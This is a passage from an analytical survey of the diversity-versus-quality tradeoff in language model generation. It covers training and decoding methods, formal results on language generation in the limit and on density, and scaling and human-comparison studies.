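The strongest results from 2026 are in *CreativeInstruct* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026). It trains a single model to insert special markers that open a creative passage, in which the model writes more like a base model. On stories, its diversity equaled or exceeded that of systems with several models, without a loss of quality. Human annotators rated its text as more creative than the ordinary post-trained model's in 70.3 percent of cases. This is the best human evidence among these methods, although it concerns creativity rather than overall quality. The method requires extra training, but afterwards only one model has to run, rather than a base model for variety and a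 post-trained model for quality.

The added variety can also help later training. In reinforcement learning, a model tries several solutions to a problem and learns from those that work, which is difficult when all its attempts are alike. Starting from the *CreativeInstruct* model led to a final score on MATH, a set of competition problems, about 5 percentage points higher than starting from the ordinary model. *PRISM* (2026), which has the same purpose, trains a model to respond to a control over its sampling. This preserved diversity while the model trained on mathematics and programming.

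Two other methods let users control variety. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains a model with special mode tokens, so that changing the token in the input changes the kind of answer. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) first trains a base model on more creative writing, which leaves it unable to follow instructions. It then restores this ability by adding back the difference between the original post-trained and base models, multiplied by a number s between 0 and 1. Raising s should make the model follow instructions better but preserve less of the creative training. Adjusting s therefore probably moves the model along a frontier, and any outward shift of that frontier would have to come from the creative training and the reinforcement learning that follows.

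All these training methods require access to the model's weights, which most users of commercial models don't have. But they add little or no computation each time the model writes.

### Guidance in text diffusion models

Text diffusion models refine a whole passage over many steps, so a program can intervene before the content is settled. *Denoising Time Matters* found that the early steps mostly determine what the text is about and the later ones its wording. Its method adds random noise to the prompt's embedding in the early steps and gradually reduces the noise to zero. Each output therefore starts from a slightly different version of the prompt, but the model settles the final wording using the original prompt.

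In a test with 250 story prompts and 16 stories per prompt, this method raised the diversity of meaning for a model called LLaDA from 34.8 to 41.0, while GPT-4o's rating of the stories' coherence barely changed, from 6.05 to 5.98. For a second model, TraDo, diversity rose only from 52.2 to 53.8, with coherence at 6.10. Top-p sampling reached 53.5 with a coherence of 6.21, so the new method offered no clear improvement there. The noise also needs limits. In another test, the quality score was 6.73 with unrestricted noise and 7.30 when the program kept the altered prompt close to the original.

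*Exploring More to Solve More* (Jingwei Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes another method, which makes a passage less repetitive by steering each token away from the meanings of nearby tokens. When asked for five prompts for pictures of a dog, the ordinary model ended all five with "a blue sky in the background", while the guided model gave each dog a different breed and setting. The paper reports a better tradeoff between distinct-2 and perplexity. But distinct-2 here measures repetition within a text, and perplexity favors predictable writing, so the result doesn't show that separate stories became more varied without getting worse.

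The method also raised the share of programming problems that at least one of 32 attempts solved from 41.1 to 55.8 percent at a temperature of 0.2, which suggests more variety between outputs. However, the ordinary model did about as well at a temperature of 0.7, so raising the temperature alone could have produced much of the gain. The guidance slowed generation by about 7 percent and requires access to the model's logits and embeddings.

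*D5P4* (Lys, Gripon and colleagues, 2026) instead chooses among unfinished drafts. At each step, it expands several drafts into a larger pool and keeps a set whose members are both probable and different from one another. It scores a set by the determinant of a table of similarities between its members. For two equally good drafts with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s², which falls from 0.75 at a similarity of 0.5 to 0.19 at 0.9, so it rarely keeps two near-duplicates.

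As Lys and colleagues increased the pressure for diversity, the outputs at first became less similar with almost no change in perplexity. Past a certain point, perplexity rose sharply. The same happened with the two other search methods they tested, one of them based on temperature, but *D5P4* could take the most pressure before perplexity rose sharply. All three methods ran the model equally often, so the advantage didn't come from extra computation. They again measured quality by perplexity, this time using a separate model, so the test shows a better tradeoff between variety and predictability, but not whether readers would prefer the text.

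## Is the tradeoff unavoidable?

In one sense the tradeoff is unavoidable, because on a Pareto frontier any gain in diversity lowers quality by definition. The more important question is whether something inherent in language generation fixes the frontier, or whether better models could have much more of both. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) takes the pessimistic view that creativity and factuality are "fundamentally at odds" in probabilistic generation. But in its formal argument, the two are competing objectives for a model of fixed total capacity, which comes close to assuming the conclusion.

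### Sampling from an imperfect ranking

A stronger argument is that temperature and truncation change the probabilities of a model's tokens but not their order. If the model ranks an invalid token above a valid one, neither method can make the invalid token less probable than the valid one.

Suppose a story continues from "The old sailor kept his memories in a", and only six tokens have nonzero probability. "Box", "chest", "teapot" and "song" are valid next words, while "are" and "of" are invalid. Two models assign the same six probabilities but rank the words differently. The table shows what happens as a truncation method keeps more tokens. Invalid words are in italics, and the error columns give the percentage of draws that produce one.

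| Tokens kept | Probability of the last one, percent | Last token, model A | Errors, model A | Last token, model B | Errors, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | box | 0 | box | 0 |
| 2 | 25 | chest | 0 | chest | 0 |
| 3 | 15 | *are* | 18.8 | teapot | 0 |
| 4 | 10 | teapot | 16.7 | song | 0 |
| 5 | 6 | *of* | 21.9 | *are* | 6.3 |
| 6 | 4 | song | 21.0 | *of* | 10.0 |

With model A, any cutoff that includes "teapot" also includes "are", so allowing a third valid word leads to an error in about one draw in six. A rule could skip some high-ranking tokens, but the probabilities alone give no reason to skip "are" rather than "chest". With model B, a cutoff after four tokens allows every valid word and no errors. If the program truncates first, it can then raise the temperature until all four words are equally likely, and the text will still make sense.

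Even if a model ranks every valid word above every invalid one, the sampling method still has to estimate where the valid words end. Top-p, min-p and top-H are attempts to solve this problem.

The argument is sound, but it applies only to one model's probabilities for one prompt. Better training can improve the ranking, and a different prompt produces different probabilities. If the request mentions a teapot, "teapot" may become the most likely word. This helps explain how methods that randomize a story's ideas can shift the frontier. Discarding bad drafts also helps, because whoever judges them has information that isn't in the token probabilities. The conflict therefore comes from the model's mistakes about what is valid, and it shrinks as the model makes fewer of them.

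### A game with an unknown language

Could any learner, however powerful, eliminate those mistakes and still cover the whole range of valid text? *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) turns a version of this problem into a game. The game starts with a list of candidate languages. A language here is any infinite set of strings, such as all the sentences a grammar allows. The list can be infinite, but it must be countable, meaning its entries can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

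An adversary secretly picks one language, K, and reveals its strings one by one, in any order, as long as every string eventually appears. After each one, the generator must produce a string that the adversary hasn't revealed, and it gets no feedback on whether its answer was valid. The generator succeeds if, after some finite number of steps, every string it produces belongs to K.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a single algorithm succeeds for every countable list. This is surprising because Mark Gold showed in 1967 that a learner generally can't identify K from such examples, even when the candidates are simple.

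An example with numbers in place of strings shows how generation can be easier than identification. One candidate contains all positive whole numbers. The others are L_1, L_2, L_3 and so on, where L_n contains the numbers from 1 to n plus all the powers of two. If the adversary has revealed the numbers from 1 to 100, K could be the full set, L_100 or L_5000. A generator can avoid errors by producing only powers of two, which belong to every candidate. But if K is the full set, the generator misses almost all of it, since only 20 of the first million numbers are powers of two.

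Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm has the same weakness. It keeps moving to narrower languages that fit the evidence, so it eventually ends up inside K, but possibly in a tiny part of it. They compare its early errors to hallucination and its later narrowness to mode collapse, and leave open whether a better algorithm could avoid both.

### How much of the language can a generator cover?

The answer depends on the definition of breadth. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) uses the strictest one. In its main setting, the training examples are random draws from K, and the trained generator has a fixed set of strings it can produce. The generator is valid if this set contains nothing outside K, and it has breadth if the set contains every string of K that was not in the training data.

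They proved that no token-by-token generator can achieve both in the limit if K comes from a list on which identification is impossible. The number example shows why. The generator's set must eventually exclude 101 if K is L_100, but include it if K is the full set. A generator that always ended up with the right set would in effect have identified K. The result still holds if the generator is allowed to miss any finite number of strings, at least for generators whose set eventually stops changing.

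Kalavasis and colleagues show that a learner given both valid and invalid strings, labeled as such, can achieve validity and full breadth for every countable list. They suggest that feedback in post-training could supply the invalid examples. In practice, post-training has tended to make answers less varied, perhaps because preference ratings also penalize valid answers that people like less.

Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, asked for a share of the language instead of all of it. They put the strings of K in a fixed order and count how many of the first N the generator ever produces:

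lower density = lim inf (N → ∞) of [strings produced among the first N] / N

The "lim inf" is the lowest level that this share keeps returning to as N grows. No algorithm can guarantee a lower density above 1/2, even if it knows K, because the adversary can always reveal the first string that neither side has used. Kleinberg and Wei found an algorithm that guarantees 1/8, and they raised the guarantee to the maximum of 1/2 in *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025).

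In the number example, a simple rule reaches one half. Whenever the adversary reveals a new number that isn't a power of two, the generator produces the smallest number that neither side has used. Otherwise, it produces a new power of two. If K is L_100, the adversary can reveal only 93 numbers that aren't powers of two, so the generator makes at most 93 mistakes, however long the game lasts. If K is the full set, the generator claims about one number for each one the adversary claims. The rule works because the generator takes a risk only when it gets new evidence that K is broad.

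The limit of one half comes from the turn-taking, not from a conflict between validity and breadth. A generator that produced nine strings per turn could cover nine tenths. But the generator reaches this breadth only over time. Kleinberg and Wei also studied generators that name the language they are working from at each step. For some lists, such a generator must keep returning to languages that make up an ever smaller share of K, though its total output can still be broad.

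A high overall share can also hide large gaps. Suppose a generator produces every number except the first k numbers after 2^k, for every k. It misses only 190 of the first million numbers, and its density is 1, but the gaps grow without limit. A language model with a similar fault might write well about most subjects but produce nothing useful about one large subject.

*Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) therefore uses lower Banach density, the share that the generator covers in the worst large region. By this definition the conflict returns, because some lists force the density to zero. In *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Wei (2026) found that when strings are arranged along a line, the best possible density can be anything from 0 to 1/2, depending on the list. In two or more dimensions, a generator that does as well as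 possible for one K may have to do worse for another. This case is closer to real text, which embeddings place in a space of many dimensions.

### What the theorems leave out

None of these theorems applies directly to a trained model, mainly because their definitions of breadth ignore how often a string appears. A model that compared time to a river 999 times in a thousand would still have full breadth if it could also produce every other valid metaphor. Yet that kind of repetition is the problem in the experiments on mode collapse.

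Plain sampling has full breadth by the strictest definition, because the softmax gives every token, and therefore every string, some probability. That includes invalid strings, so plain sampling can never be fully valid. Truncation can make a model valid only by removing strings it could otherwise produce, and some of these may be good.

The theorems also concern what happens eventually, with unlimited examples and computation. They put no general limit on how long a generator may keep making mistakes, so a real model might never benefit from the positive results. The negative results may not apply to real models either, because they depend on an infinite list of candidates, and identification is always possible in the limit when the list is finite. Finally, the game treats every string as either valid or invalid, but the coherence of a story is a matter of degree.

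Kalavasis and colleagues list as an open problem how much of the language a generator must miss if it is allowed a certain error rate. An answer would be the theoretical counterpart of the charts that plot quality against diversity. The density results cover only the case where errors eventually stop.

A result by Kalai and Vempala, which Kalavasis and colleagues discuss, comes closer to real models because it involves probabilities. It concerns calibrated models, whose probabilities match the true frequencies. Under certain assumptions about the facts and the training data,

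rate of false statements ≥ share of facts seen only once in training − miscalibration − 1/√n

where n is the number of training examples. If a fifth of the facts appear only once in a million examples, a perfectly calibrated model makes false statements at least 19.9 percent of the time. It can do better by giving up calibration, for example by avoiding rare facts, but this narrows its output. That is a real tradeoff between accuracy and breadth. It matters less for fiction, where an invented detail usually isn't an error.

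### Does the tradeoff persist as models grow?

Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Combinatorial Creativity* with a task that has exact scores for novelty and usefulness. They created a random network of 17,576 imaginary concepts, named AAA to ZZZ, and 52,728 links between them, each labeled with a letter. A prompt asks for a path from one concept to another, and may require some labels and forbid others. For example, a path from AAA to CCC might have to include a link labeled b and avoid any labeled q. The prompt doesn't show the network, so the model has to remember the links from training.

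The novelty of a path with h links is

novelty = α_h · h + α_r · S

where S is the average surprise of its labels, so long paths and rare labels count as novel. The two α values are fixed weights. A path that breaks any constraint has a utility of zero. Otherwise, its utility rises with the number of constraints in the prompt. The creativity score is novelty multiplied by utility.

Schapiro and colleagues trained models with about 1, 10 and 100 million parameters, using GPT-2's design, and tested them with up to five constraints per prompt. At all three sizes, the paths became less novel as the number of constraints rose, and larger models did no better in this respect, although the creativity score improved with size and training. They conclude that the tradeoff may be fundamental to current language models, and suggest that it could explain why models propose research ideas that seem original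 but prove impractical.

The evidence for this conclusion is weak. The researchers controlled usefulness by adding constraints, so the experiment compares easy prompts with hard ones, not different answers to the same prompt. Every constrained problem had a solution with as many links as the original path, so the network didn't force the paths to become shorter. They may have become shorter because the models failed more often on long paths when there were more constraints, which would leave mostly short paths to score as valid.

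Training also did little to encourage novelty, because the training solutions came from a search method that finds the shortest valid path. Greedy decoding produced one path per problem, so the experiment didn't measure diversity or test whether sampling would help. The largest model was less than a seventh the size of GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model. Schapiro and colleagues acknowledge that their data are synthetic and their models small.

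Two 2026 papers bear on the same claim, although neither repeats the path task with larger models. *CreativeBench* (2026) found that scaling helps models combine existing ideas more than it helps them explore new solutions. Gemini 3 Pro improved at combining ideas but declined slightly at exploring. The paper suggests that larger models rely more on routine solutions, but this is a conjecture. The gain in combining ideas is consistent with the path experiment, where the creativity score also rose with model size.

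*CreativityNeuro* (2026) alters a model's weights to make its answers more unusual. Before the change, ratings of the answers' originality and utility had a correlation of −0.49. A tradeoff often produces a negative correlation like this, but this one explains only about 24 percent of the variation in either rating, so many answers could still be both original and useful.

The altered model's answers were less useful. The paper calls this an expected result of a mathematical limit that Lav Varshney, a co-author of *Combinatorial Creativity*, published in 2019. I don't find this defense convincing, because it would excuse almost any method that made answers stranger and worse. A better test is whether the frontier moved. The paper measured the region of possible ratings that at least one answer matched or beat on originality, surprise and utility at once. This region grew by 15.2 percent,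 but the gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.18).

### The comparison with people

Human writing suggests that current models are well short of any fundamental limit on combining diversity with quality. In the earlier comparisons, groups of people gave more varied answers than models did, with no sign that their answers made less sense. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) examines the tradeoff within individual texts, using 8,618 annotations in which expert writers judged whether expressions in human and AI text were novel, made sense and suited their context. Expressions with rarer word sequences tended to suit their context less well in text by open-source models, but not in human text.

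This is what we would expect from the ranking argument if people are better than these models at telling a fresh phrase from a wrong one. It also suggests that the link between novelty and error is not a general property of language. But the result is a correlation within existing texts, so it doesn't show how either group would write if pushed to be more novel. Rarity was also a poor guide to creativity overall, since the experts considered only about 9 percent of the expressions in the rarest quarter to be creative.

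People face a tradeoff too. Nakajima and colleagues describe a 2018 study by Heinen and Johnson in which people responded to a noun with a verb. Random answers were the most novel and least appropriate, common answers were the least novel and most appropriate, and creative answers fell in between. People may be able to achieve more novelty than a model at the same level of appropriateness, but they still lose some of one as they gain more of the other.

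Comparing a group of people with one model is also unfair, as the car recommendations showed. Each person can give their most obvious answer and the group's answers will still vary, but the model has to depart from its most obvious answer to produce the same variety. A fairer test would compare the quality of ten different stories by one person with that of ten different stories by one model. It would also give both the same chance to revise, since people often correct a draft before anyone else sees it.

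Even a clear human advantage wouldn't show what holds models back. Nakajima and colleagues hypothesize that training and alignment make models' answers more appropriate but less novel, which would move models along the frontier. Some of the apparent tradeoff may also come from the metrics. If a study measures quality by predictability and novelty by rarity, the two scores will tend to move in opposite directions even for a perfect writer.
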